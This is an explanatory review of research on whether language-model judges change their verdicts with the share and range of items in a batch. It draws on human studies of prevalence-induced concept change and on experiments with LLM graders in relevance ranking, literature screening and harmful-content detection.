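# Do language-model judges change their verdicts with the mix of items in a batch?

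## How the mix of items shifts human verdicts, and how models judge in batches

A language-model judge is a language model that grades material, such as by scoring exam answers, labeling search results as relevant or irrelevant, or accepting and rejecting chatbot replies. Developers use these judges in place of human raters, mostly because people are slow and expensive. A judge can grade each item in a fresh context containing only the instructions and that item (isolated evaluation), or grade many items in one context (batch evaluation).

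Suppose a company has a judge mark customer-service replies as acceptable or flawed. The judge passes an accurate but curt reply when it is in a batch with forty replies, half of them rude or plainly wrong. Given the same instructions, it marks the same reply flawed in a second batch where nearly all the others are warm and correct. Only the mix has changed, meaning how many items of each kind the context holds and how extreme they are. The example is invented, but people do behave like this in laboratories, which is the main reason to suspect that models do too.

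The threshold is the point on the underlying scale at which the verdict changes, here from acceptable to flawed. In the example, the threshold moved because a smaller fault was enough to make a reply count as flawed when the replies around it were good. Contrast is a shift like this one, away from the surrounding items. Assimilation is a shift towards them, as when a middling reply passes because most of its neighbours passed. Prevalence is the share of items that truly belong to the category the judge is looking for.

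### Dots, faces and research proposals

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments on what people do when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. In the first, 21 Harvard students judged 1,000 dots whose colour ranged from very purple to very blue. Each dot appeared for half a second, and the student then pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue", without feedback. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the spectrum throughout. For the other, the share of blue dots was 50% for the first 200 trials, fell in steps to 40%, 28% and 16%, and stayed at 6% from trial 351 to the end.

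The first group gave the same dots the same verdicts at the end as at the start, but the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category when its clear members become rare.

Their paper gives the size of the shift as a displaced curve and a regression coefficient, which are hard to picture. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, repeated the task with 60 younger and 60 older adults and gave percentages for one dot, a third of the way from purple to blue. In the condition where blue dots became rare, 19% of the younger adults called this dot blue in the first 200 trials, and 73% did in the last 200. Among the older adults, the figure rose from 30% to 58%. Devine and colleagues chose the dot as an illustration,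 so it presumably shows the effect near its largest.

Can people stop themselves? Mostly they could not. Levari and colleagues told one set of participants in advance that blue dots were going to become less common, and the shift appeared anyway. In another experiment, with 91 students, they asked some participants to respond the same way whenever a dot came up again, and offered others a $10 bonus on top if they were among the five most consistent. Measured against the group with stable prevalence, the coefficient for the shift was about 22 with no special instruction, 28 with the instruction alone and 15 with the instruction and the money. So payment seems to have helped somewhat, and the bare instruction, if anything, made matters worse. (A one-in-many chance of $10 is not much of an incentive, and a larger one might do more.)

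A sudden drop in the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% produced about the same shift as a gradual one. When blue dots started out rare and became common, the shift reversed, and participants called fewer of the in-between dots blue. This reversal rules out the explanation that people say "blue" more freely as they get tired.

The other two experiments used faces and written proposals instead of colours. In the first, 48 students looked at 800 computer-generated faces and said whether each person was a threat. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to count more neutral ones as threats. The second experiment is the closest to what a model judge does, because the items were short texts and the question was about ethics. In it, 84 students played members of an ethics review board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for experiments, which several hundred online raters had scored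 beforehand. One ambiguous proposal was to hand people a plant, tell them it relieves itching, and record their reaction when it causes itching. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

The effect looks less dependable with texts than with dots. When Devine and colleagues reran the ethics task, young adults' rejection rate for one fairly dubious proposal rose from 33% to 50%, but older adults showed no significant shift. One possible reason is that earlier proposals had longer to fade from memory. In the original experiments, about five seconds passed between proposals, compared with about 850 milliseconds between dots.

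### Two explanations

Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965, starts from the idea that people do not read values off a fixed internal scale. They place each item relative to the others they have met, and they do it in two ways at once. In symbols:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judged value. R is the item's place in the range, from 0 for the mildest item in the set to 1 for the most extreme. F is the item's rank, measured as the share of the other items that are milder. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the range counts relative to the rank.

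Suppose the curt reply is scored on a scale of badness, again with w = 0.5. It lies midway between the best and worst replies in the batch, so R = 0.5. If half the other replies are milder, F is also 0.5 and J = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. If we then replace most of the bad replies with good ones but keep the worst, so that the range stays the same and 80% of the other replies are milder, F rises to 0.8 and J = 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65. A judge that flags every reply with J above 0.60 passes the curt reply in the first batch and flags it in the second. The cut-off on J is the same in both batches, but the threshold has dropped on the underlying scale of badness, which is the scale that matters to anyone using the verdicts.

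The formula also implies a way to cancel the effect. To bring J back to 0.50 while F stays at 0.8, R has to fall to 0.2. If the best reply has a badness of 0, the curt one 5 and the worst 10, the worst reply's badness would have to rise to 25. According to Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), Levari tried a similar manipulation in a 2022 follow-up. He widened the range of the rare category as it became rarer, and the shift shrank or disappeared. That is good evidence for the theory. It also means that two batches with the same share of flawed items can affect a verdict differently if one of them contains a much worse item.

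The second explanation is about order. Robert Wilson proposed in 2018 that each verdict depends on the current item, a general leaning towards one answer, and two running totals, one of past items and one of past responses, in which recent ones count for more. As Devine and colleagues describe the model, the two totals have opposite effects. Past items shift the next verdict in the opposite direction, so an ambiguous dot looks bluer after a purple one. But people also tend to repeat their past responses, so someone who has just pressed "not blue" is inclined to press it again.

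Wilson's equation has no term for prevalence. The pushes are there on every trial, and a change in the mix only stops them from cancelling. In a simplified example, each purple dot pushes one unit towards "blue", each blue dot pushes one unit the other way, and every dot counts half as much as the one after it. When half the dots are blue, the pushes add up to zero on average. When 6% are blue, they add up to an average of 1.76 units towards "blue", out of a possible 2.

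A long run of purple dots also produces a long run of "not blue" responses, which influence later judgments in the opposite direction from the dots themselves. In most people, the past items have the stronger effect. In the experiment by Devine and colleagues, older adults gave more weight to their own earlier responses in the dot task than younger adults did, and their thresholds moved less. An evaluator with a strong enough tendency to repeat its responses would show assimilation rather than stable judgments.

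In principle, shuffling the items could distinguish the explanations. Shuffling leaves the range and ranks of the full set unchanged, so a pure range-frequency judge who knows the whole set gives the same verdicts, while a sequential judge may not. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* replicated the colour shift in two experiments, but the colour data don't show which explanation is right, because both range-frequency theory and a 1984 theory of how people set their criterion from trial to trial could predict the shift's size and time course. Separate evidence suggests that order appears to affect people who assess search results. *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation* found that human annotators are likely to label a document differently depending on the quality of the last one they judged for the same query.

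### When people miss what is rare

A much older body of research found that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, the opposite of what the findings so far suggest. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search, and his colleagues had people look for guns and knives in simulated X-rays of luggage. When the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, the searchers missed a far larger share of the weapons. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it also affects experts. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of the cancers at ordinary clinical prevalence, and 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common.

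In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and colleagues (2021) suspected that feedback explained the difference between the two findings. They had people judge 600 dots with a right-or-wrong signal after each verdict and another 600 without one. In both runs, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after trial 200. Once blue dots were rare, the 51 participants in the analysis called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so the shift came from their threshold for calling a dot blue.

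Lyu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. People without feedback can keep track only of their own answers. After repeatedly saying "no", they suspect that they have become too strict and become more lenient. Feedback lets people track their mistakes, which are mostly false alarms when targets are rare, so they become stricter. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found much the same when people searched for a letter T among Ls. With feedback, 106 participants missed more targets when targets were rare. Without it, another 98 showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms.

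Reviewing the field, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) judge the low-prevalence effect the more consistent of the two. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, they asked novices and medical professionals to identify abnormal blood cells. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal as abnormal cells became rarer, though the professionals less so. Without feedback, neither group shifted significantly. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study with pictures of skin lesions, had similar results, with only a weak and non-significant widening of the category when there was no feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe add that people can show the low-prevalence effect without feedback if they know, or have been told, that targets are rare.

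So "as human raters do" could mean a shift in either direction, and it is not obvious which kind of human rater a model judge should resemble. A judge working through a batch ordinarily gets no feedback, which suggests it would widen its idea of a flaw as flaws become rare. But its instructions may state how common flaws are, and its training may have given it expectations of its own, which suggests it would be reluctant to report them. Training on labelled examples is also a form of feedback. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small recurrent neural network, very different from a modern language model, on a stream of labelled items in which one category became rare. On a test set where that category was still rare, the network recognised only 61% of its members and almost never put other items in it, whereas Levari's students erred in the opposite direction.

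### Assessors of search results

The human research closest to what model judges do comes from information retrieval, where people have for decades labelled documents by their relevance to a query to build test collections for search engines. In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013) started different groups of assessors on highly relevant, moderately relevant or irrelevant documents, then gave everyone the same mixed set. Assessors who had started with less relevant documents scored later ones higher. This effect, called threshold priming, is another example of contrast, here in graded scores for ordinary text. Scholer and colleagues concluded that assessors should see documents of several relevance levels early on, so that they calibrate on a balanced sample.

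Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, found a similar shift when they varied how they chose the surrounding documents. Assessors judged a given population of documents relevant 54% of the time when the other documents came from random sampling or from the cases a classifier was least sure about. They judged the same population relevant 42% of the time when the other documents were the ones the classifier rated most likely to be relevant. This 12-point difference is much smaller than the swing for the purplish dot, but it is an average over all the documents, including those that were never in doubt, and it is large for a collection that people treat as ground truth.

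### Lists and conversations

Batch evaluation by a language model comes in two formats. In the list format, one prompt holds the instructions followed by all the items, usually numbered, and the model writes out a numbered list of verdicts. In the conversation format, the user sends the first item, the model replies with a verdict, the user sends the second, and so on, with every earlier item and verdict still in the context. (The "batch" services that AI companies sell are something else. They process many separate requests together at a discount, and each request can perfectly well hold a single item.)

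People use lists because the instructions, which can run to pages, need to appear only once, and because they hope that a judge given all the items at once will apply one standard to them. Conversations tend to be unplanned. They happen when items arrive over time, a software agent works through a queue of tickets, or someone pastes in one essay after another and asks for a mark.

A language model writes its output a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. In a list, all forty items come before the first verdict, so the verdict on item 1 can depend on item 40. In a conversation, the model judges item 1 before item 40 arrives. A range-frequency effect could be at full strength from the first verdict in a list, but would have to build up over a conversation. In both formats, the fortieth verdict comes after thirty-nine earlier verdicts from the same model, so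 the model could repeat earlier verdicts in either.

Most of the human experiments showed people one item at a time, without letting them see later items, much like the conversation format. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), the model study that follows most directly from the work on human assessors, tested for threshold priming with lists. A difference between its results and the human ones might therefore come from the format rather than from the models.

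People and models also differ in whether a batch affects their later judgments. In the skin-lesion study, a block of rare targets with feedback made participants more reluctant to say "yes" in the next block. A language model's parameters do not change while it judges, so any shift in its threshold lasts only as long as the batch is in its context, unless the software around it keeps some memory. This makes the question easier to study in models than in people, because an experimenter can give the same judge the same item in a hundred different contexts without one attempt affecting the next.

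### What changes when nothing has shifted

Some of what happens to a judge's results when targets become rare is plain arithmetic and has nothing to do with thresholds. Take a judge with fixed error rates. It flags 90% of the flawed items it meets and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, whatever else is in the batch. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are flawed. For 1,000 items:

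| Prevalence of flawed items | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 69% |
| 6% | 54 of 60 | 94 of 940 | 36% |

When 50% of items are flawed, nine in ten flags are right, but when only 6% are flawed, nearly two in three flags are wrong. The judge treats every item exactly as before, but more of the items are sound and can be flagged by mistake. Someone reading through the flagged items could easily conclude that the judge had become fussy.

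If the judge's threshold also shifts at 6% prevalence, so that it becomes stricter and flags 95% of the flawed items and 15% of the sound ones, it flags 57 flawed and 141 sound items, and precision is 29%. The lower prevalence alone caused the fall from 90% to 36%, and only the last seven points come from the change in the judge's behaviour. Nobody could separate the two effects using the precision figure without knowing the error rates beforehand.

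This mistake is easy to make. Albrecht and Spektor describe concept change as high recall (the share of true members that get flagged) with low precision for the rare category. The fixed judge in the bottom row of the table has 90% recall and 36% precision, even though its concept of a flaw has not changed.

Error rates are a better guide than precision, but they can also mislead because they depend on how hard the items are. In the dot experiments, the remaining blue dots came from the same range of blues as before. Outside the laboratory, the mix of flaws usually changes as they become rarer. When a chatbot improves, its gross errors tend to disappear first, and the flawed replies that remain are subtler. A judge with a fixed threshold will then catch a smaller share of them and appear more lenient. Comparing verdicts on the same reply in two batches avoids both problems, if the comparison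 is repeated often enough to rule out the judge's ordinary variation on close calls.

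## The view that model judges move their threshold against the mix

On this view, model judges show contrast, as Scholer's assessors did. The first evidence came from an experiment that placed the same passages after good ones and then after bad ones.

### The same passages in two lists

In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Nuo Chen and five co-authors adapted the threshold-priming experiment for language models. They took ten search queries from a 2019 collection in which human assessors had graded passages from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (devoted to the query and containing the exact answer). They ran 20 trials for each query, and in each trial they placed the same four or eight grade-2 passages at the end of two lists. One list opened with four or eight grade-3 passages, and the other opened with the same number of grade-0 passages. The judge scored each list in one pass at temperature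 0, which makes a model's output most repeatable.

The two lists ended with the same passages, so a consistent difference in those passages' scores had to come from the openers. The table gives the difference in points, averaged over the ten queries. A positive number means contrast, with the passages scoring higher after irrelevant openers than after excellent ones. The number in brackets is how many of the ten queries showed statistically significant contrast.

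| Judge | 4 openers, 4 test passages | 4 openers, 8 test passages | 8 openers, 8 test passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 (8) | 0.38 (8) | 0.56 (9) |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 (9) | 0.50 (9) | 0.77 (9) |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.39 (8) | 0.17 (6) | 0.13 (4) |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.39 (8) | 0.02 (2) | −0.05 (2) |

The shifts for the two GPT models are big on a scale that runs only from 0 to 3. The widest gap came from a query about the life cycle of fleas, where GPT-3.5 gave the test passages an average score of 0.61 after eight excellent opening passages and 1.84 after eight irrelevant ones.

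The size of the gap also follows the mix fairly well. When the number of test passages rose from four to eight, with four openers in both cases, the openers' share of the list fell from a half to a third, and the gap shrank for all four judges. When eight openers brought the share back to a half, the gap widened again for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. These two were probably the better judges of the four, and they shifted the most, so the effect is hard to dismiss as a weakness of poor models.

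LLaMA2-70B was the exception, scoring the test passages slightly higher after the excellent openers (1.75 against 1.70) when there were eight openers and eight test passages. This contradicts the abstract's claim that contrast appeared "regardless of the combination and model used". However, the reversal was weak (p = 0.049) and varied by query. The model showed significant assimilation on five queries and significant contrast on two, so the near-zero average difference combines sizeable shifts in both directions. Chen and his co-authors suggest that anchoring, in which a high first score pulls up later scores, might explain the reversal, but they did not test this.

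Even where the results are clear, the experiment has no isolated scores to show whether the excellent openers lowered the test passages' scores, the irrelevant ones raised them, or both. It also reused some passages many times. The query about exons had only 15 passages of grade 2, so 20 trials with eight test passages each used every one about eleven times, and the very small p-values probably exaggerate the amount of independent evidence. A passage with part of the answer may also seem less useful once the judge has read eight passages with all of it, which would lower the score without any change in how strict the judge is.

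The openers also always came first, so the experiment didn't separate the effect of the mix from the effect of order. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, tried to separate the two for one small model they had fine-tuned to identify relevant documents. They had it judge the same relevant document 30 times in lists of ten. Reordering the list accounted for about 36% of the variance in the verdicts, and swapping the other documents for about 9%. They drew the other documents at random from one set of search results, so the mix can't have varied much, and the 9% presumably underestimates its effect in lists as lopsided as Chen's. Still, some of the apparent effect of the mix in the 2024 experiment may be due to order.

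All four of its judges date from 2024 or earlier, and no company would choose them today.

### What one acceptance does to the next proposal

The most recent support for contrast comes from Li and Ding (2026), who tested newer models. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept or reject 30 research proposals in one context, and repeated this 200 times, each time in a new random order. Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance.

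Part of that gap would appear even if the judge ignored its earlier verdicts. Suppose a judge always accepts the same 21 proposals and rejects the other nine, whatever their order. After an acceptance, 20 of the 29 remaining proposals are ones it would accept, or 69.0%. After a rejection, 21 of the 29 are, or 72.4%. With 30 proposals, this effect can produce a gap of at most 3.4 points, and Gemini's gap was 6.4 points.

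Li and Ding remove the arithmetic by fitting an equation to the verdicts. Slightly simplified, it is:

log-odds of acceptance = q + βY + u

Here q is the quality of the proposal, Y is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 if it rejected it, and u is how lenient the judge is in that batch. The full version has another term for the first proposal, which has no predecessor. If β is negative, the judge is less likely to accept a proposal of a given quality after accepting the previous one than after rejecting it.

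The estimate of β was negative for all three judges. For Gemini it was −0.53, which means that a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance after a rejection has a 37% chance after an acceptance. For Claude Haiku it was −1.06, which lowers the 50% chance to 26%, and the two verdicts before the previous one also had an effect, with coefficients of −0.38 and −0.31. Li and Ding tested the equation on 100 new batches for each judge, comparing how often each kind of verdict followed another with what the equation predicted. Of 36 such frequencies, 34 fell within the predicted range.

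This is not direct evidence about the mix, because every batch held the same 30 proposals. But the equation suggests how the mix could matter without having its own term, much as in Wilson's account of human judgment. If Gemini accepted a tenth of a poor batch and nine tenths of a good one, earlier acceptances would make acceptance less likely far more often in the good batch. If Gemini's coefficient stayed the same, a proposal with an even chance of acceptance in the poor batch would have about a 40% chance in the good one. With all three of Claude Haiku's coefficients, it would have about a 20% chance. Nobody has checked either number, and the coefficients might well change in batches so unlike the ones used to estimate them.

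It is also unclear what the previous verdict stands for. Judges mostly accept good proposals, so Y could be a proxy for the quality of the last proposal, which would make this contrast of the human kind. Or the model might simply avoid giving the same answer several times running. (In conversations, Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, found that a history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers moved later verdicts by about five percentage points on average.)

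Looser support comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), in which models rated how it would feel to win or lose sums between 20p and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. When GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated each sum in a separate prompt, their ratings climbed steeply over the smallest sums and then flattened out. When they rated all the sums in one list, the ratings rose almost in proportion to the money. When they had only their own earlier ratings in view, the results fell in between. So these models use neighbouring items to set their scale, as range-frequency theory supposes that people do. Marks and Vollberg did not change the mix of sums, though, so their experiment does not show which way a different mix would shift the ratings.

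Not all judges show contrast, either. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated the same answer to a question from *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, among other answers that were all correct or all wrong. The judges' ratings moved in opposite directions, and Mistral-7B showed assimilation, rating the answer higher when the other answers were correct.

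### Personalities as a remedy

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), four of whom had worked on the 2024 experiment, looked for a way to reduce the priming effect. Psychologists had found that people with certain personality traits are less prone to priming, so the team told models to imitate a person who was high or low in one of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They compared each of the ten resulting personalities with a judge that had no such instruction.

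The experiment used GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3 as judges, with 49 queries (39 in one line of the paper) from newer search collections. It had eight configurations, since each of four combinations of list lengths was tested with passages of grade 1 and of grade 2. A personality won a configuration if it made the gap between the two lists smaller than it was for the plain judge.

Low neuroticism was the most consistent setting across models, winning six of the eight configurations with each. High agreeableness won all eight with both Llama models and none with GPT-3.5. High openness, which the abstract recommends alongside low neuroticism, won eight with Llama-3-70B and seven with Llama-3-8B, but only two with GPT-3.5. The best choice therefore differed by model: low neuroticism for GPT-3.5, a tie between high agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high openness for Llama-3-70B, and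 a tie between high agreeableness and high neuroticism for Llama-3-8B.

Luck can't explain all of this. A personality that had no effect would win all eight configurations about once in 256 tries, but five of the 30 personality-model pairings did so. The number of wins doesn't measure the size of the effect, though, because a personality that shrank every gap slightly would have the same perfect record as one that eliminated them.

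The more serious problem is that Chen and colleagues did not measure accuracy, as they acknowledge. A judge that gave every passage a 2 would show no gap between the lists and come out best in every comparison, but it would be useless. An agreeable judge, or one told to be careless, could plausibly drift in that direction. Anyone considering a judge with low conscientiousness should first check whether it can still tell a good passage from a bad one.

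The follow-up also gives limited support for contrast in newer models. It measures the gap as an absolute difference, which is the same whether the test passages did better after the bad openers or after the good ones. Random variation alone would make the gap larger than zero. The Llama 3 models may have shown contrast, but these figures cannot confirm it.

### Screening papers for five literature reviews

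A systematic review surveys all the research on a question. It begins with screening, in which someone reads hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts and decides which papers to include. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5-mini screen papers for five software engineering reviews, and compared the models' decisions with those made in the reviews. The share of relevant papers ranged from 2.9% in one review to 53% in another, so this is the closest work so far to a study of prevalence in a realistic task.

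Each model judged every paper twice without any hint about prevalence, once alone and once in a shuffled batch of 20. The flip rate is the share of papers whose verdict differed between the two conditions. The net shift is the share of papers that went from exclude when judged alone to include in the batch, minus the share that went from include to exclude. A positive net shift means that the model included more papers in batches than alone.

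| Relevant papers | Papers in review | Net shift, Llama-3.3-70B | Net shift, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 1,812 | +7.8 points | −0.7 points |
| 3.5% | 2,048 | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | 1,527 | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | 955 | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | 300 | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Llama included more papers in the four reviews where relevant ones were scarce, and far fewer in the balanced one. Its flip rate ranged from 5.6% to 26.7% and averaged 16%. GPT-5-mini was steadier, with flip rates from 1.3% to 14.0% and an average of 5.7%. The net number of papers it included barely changed in the three sparsest reviews, but like Llama, it included more in the fourth sparse review and fewer in the balanced one.

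A contrast effect would produce this pattern. In the sparsest review, more than half of the random batches of 20 should contain no relevant papers, so a doubtful paper would look promising beside the others. In the balanced review, about ten of the other papers in the batch are relevant, so the same paper would look weak. Almost all the flips in the balanced review also went in one direction. Llama's figures work out to 78 papers that went from include to exclude and two that went the other way. A general increase in careless errors doesn't explain this, because it would have produced flips in both directions.

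In the review with 3.5% relevant papers, batching moved 101 papers from exclude to include, and only 29 of those moves were correct. Llama's overall score still rose, from 0.37 to 0.46, because Hida and colleagues' scoring puts much more weight on finding relevant papers than on avoiding irrelevant ones.

They also tested whether a judge that knows the true prevalence can correct for it. They reran everything with a sentence in the prompt giving the actual share of relevant papers in the review. When the models judged papers one at a time, the sentence changed 0.9% to 2.3% of Llama's verdicts and 0.5% to 6.3% of GPT-5-mini's. In batches, it changed 0.9% to 9.3% of GPT-5-mini's verdicts, in no consistent direction, and the drop in the balanced review remained.

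When Llama judged items in batches, the sentence changed none of its 6,642 verdicts. Hida and colleagues suggest that the sentence had no effect because the prompt was long. That is possible, but a complete lack of change is a little suspicious, because a software error that left the sentence out would produce the same result.

Other models do respond to this kind of information. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked open-weight models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and varied how common he said each kind was. Most of the models trained as assistants shifted their answers more than the stated rates justified. So the weak effect in the screening study may be specific to its models, its task or the wording of that one sentence.

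### Other ways to get the same pattern

Hida's table is weaker evidence for contrast than it appears. If scarce relevant papers make a judge more inclusive, the upward shift should be largest in the sparsest review and shrink as prevalence rises. But among the four sparse reviews, both Llama and GPT-5-mini shifted most in the one with the largest number of relevant papers. The pattern therefore depends heavily on the single balanced review, which contains only 15 batches of 20 papers.

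That review differs from the others in subject and inclusion criteria as well as prevalence. It covers how software engineers resolve conflicts when they merge models. GPT-5-mini also agreed least with the original decisions on this review, even when it judged papers one at a time, which suggests that the review contained more close calls. More verdicts could then flip at any prevalence. Hida and colleagues ran each condition once, with one arrangement of the batches, so their results don't show how much the verdicts would change with another shuffle.

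They lean towards a different reading, in which a judge given 20 papers at once drifts towards including a middling share of them. If a judge tends to accept roughly a third of any list, batching would make it include more papers where relevant ones are rare and fewer where they are common. Llama's results in the review with 10.5% relevant papers fit this reasonably well. Its scores imply that it included about 27% of the papers when it judged them alone and about 30% in batches. GPT-5-mini's results fit badly. It included only about 5% of the papers in that review, whether alone or in batches, although both contrast and a pull towards the middle should have raised the figure in batches.

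The two explanations overlap more than they seem to. In the range-frequency formula, a judge with w = 0 goes entirely by rank, so it accepts the same share of every batch however good or bad the papers are, just as a judge with a quota would. The explanations' predictions would differ if someone made the worst papers in a batch much worse without changing the order of merit. A judge with a quota would give the same verdicts as before, but one that also takes the range into account would rate the middle papers more favorably.

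Batching itself may also move the threshold, whatever the batch contains. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, became more permissive when it checked an answer against several criteria at once instead of one by one. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025), two larger models, Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro, instead gave passages much lower scores in a batch than alone, except at the very front of the batch, while GPT-4o's scores hardly changed. Hida and colleagues compared batches with isolated verdicts, so their net shifts combine the effects of batching and of the mix. The 2024 experiment avoids this problem by comparing one batch with another, which makes it better evidence about the mix despite its older models.

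A more direct experiment would give a language model the short written proposals from Levari's ethics task while the share of clearly unethical ones falls. It would be easy to run and would settle a good deal, but nobody appears to have published one. The nearest attempt is the recurrent network that Albrecht and Spektor trained, which came to apply the rare category less readily, not more. There also seems to be no published test that varies the mix for any 2026 flagship model. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are all cheaper members of their families. They are plausible choices for bulk grading, so their behaviour matters in practice, but it is a poor guide to the flagships. GPT-5-mini shifted less than Llama-3.3-70B, whereas in 2024 the stronger judges shifted more.

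## The view that model judges follow the majority

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, which often repeats the pattern of what came before. If the last thirty-five verdicts in a context were all "acceptable", the thirty-sixth is likely to be "acceptable" too, almost regardless of the reply. A judge might also infer how common each verdict is (the base rate) and rely on it in close cases. Either tendency would produce assimilation, in which the curt reply would pass among good replies and fail among bad ones.

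A judge can copy verdicts only if they are in its context, but it could estimate a base rate from the items alone.

The idea comes from research on labelled examples, which developers put in a prompt to show a model what they want. Tony Zhao and colleagues reported in 2021 that GPT-3 favoured the label that was most common among its examples. *BiasICL* (2025) describes the same bias in models that read medical images. The models gave positive diagnoses more often as the share of positive examples rose, and the relationship was nearly linear.

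Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested a judge for this bias. Llama-3.1-8B read four examples with verdicts, then decided whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. When three of the four examples were acceptances, it accepted 86% of the answers in one collection and 83% in another, where human annotators had accepted 56.5% and 63.5%. When three were rejections, its acceptance rate stayed within two points of the human one. This judge therefore followed the majority only when most of the examples were acceptances. The high acceptance rates come from a single set of four examples, which also had a different mix of question types from the other sets, though Ahmad and colleagues argue that question type makes too small a difference to explain them.

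Examples also serve a different purpose from the other items in a batch. A developer supplies examples for the model to imitate, but includes the other thirty-nine customer-service replies only for it to grade.

### A network with one memory unit

Albrecht and Spektor trained a small recurrent network that found only 61% of the rare category's members, which looks like a clear case of learning the base rate. It was a long short-term memory network, a 1997 design that carries a running summary from one item to the next, and it had one unit to hold that summary. Each item was a number between 0 and 1, and numbers above 0.5 mostly belonged to the category that would become rare. The two categories were about equally common in the first 500 training items. In the last 500, and in the test set, nine in ten numbers were below 0.5.

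Randomness in the labels, rather than bias, may explain the 61%. The published results include 161 members of the rare category among 999 test items, but only a tenth of the items, about 100, should have come from above 0.5. The formula for the labels could account for the rest. It gives each number a probability of belonging to the category, and this probability is just under a half for numbers just under 0.5. If the labels were random draws from that formula, about 155 items in 1,000 would carry the rare label, and only 93 of them would lie above 0.5. An unbiased network with its cutoff at exactly 0.5 would then find 93 of the 155, or 60%.

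This is an inference, because the paper describes the true category as depending only on which side of 0.5 a number falls. But it fits the finding that networks trained throughout on equally common categories behaved much the same on the lopsided test. That would be odd if the cause were a base rate learned in training.

Even if the bias is real, it may not carry over from a one-unit network to a language model. Albrecht and Spektor report that adding units made no difference, so size may not be the main problem. The more important difference is that their network adjusted its weights to fit correct labels, while a judge reading a batch has fixed parameters and nobody correcting it. At best, the network is a model of how training could leave a judge with a preference for common verdicts, much as people with feedback come to miss rare targets. It is hardly evidence about how forty replies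 in a context will affect a judge's verdicts.

### Harmful sentences in long lists

The experiment in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) is much closer to batch evaluation. The researchers drew sentences at random from three collections of tweets and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled for hate speech, offensive language or toxicity, and arranged them in numbered lists. The lists in the main experiment ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, or very roughly 20 to 200 sentences, and 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of each list was harmful. Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B had to identify the harmful sentences by number. The researchers ran each setting 128 times with new random draws.

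As the harmful share rose, all three models caught more of the harmful sentences, and more of their flags were right. The rise in recall is a change in the models' behaviour, because the harmful sentences came from the same pool at every share and so were no easier to recognise at 50% than at 5%.

Part of the rise in precision is arithmetic, and that part can be large. When Llama judged comments for toxicity one at a time, it caught 98% of the toxic ones both in the full collection, where 11% were toxic, and in a balanced sample. Its precision was 28% in the full collection and 76% in the balanced sample.

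When the models judged items one at a time, they flagged far too many. Llama flagged 37% of the comments in the toxicity collection, more than three times the true share, and 71% of the sentences in the hate-speech collection, where 38% were hateful. When the items came in lists, the models flagged close to the true share. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps a model estimate how many sentences are harmful but doesn't give it enough information to tell which ones.

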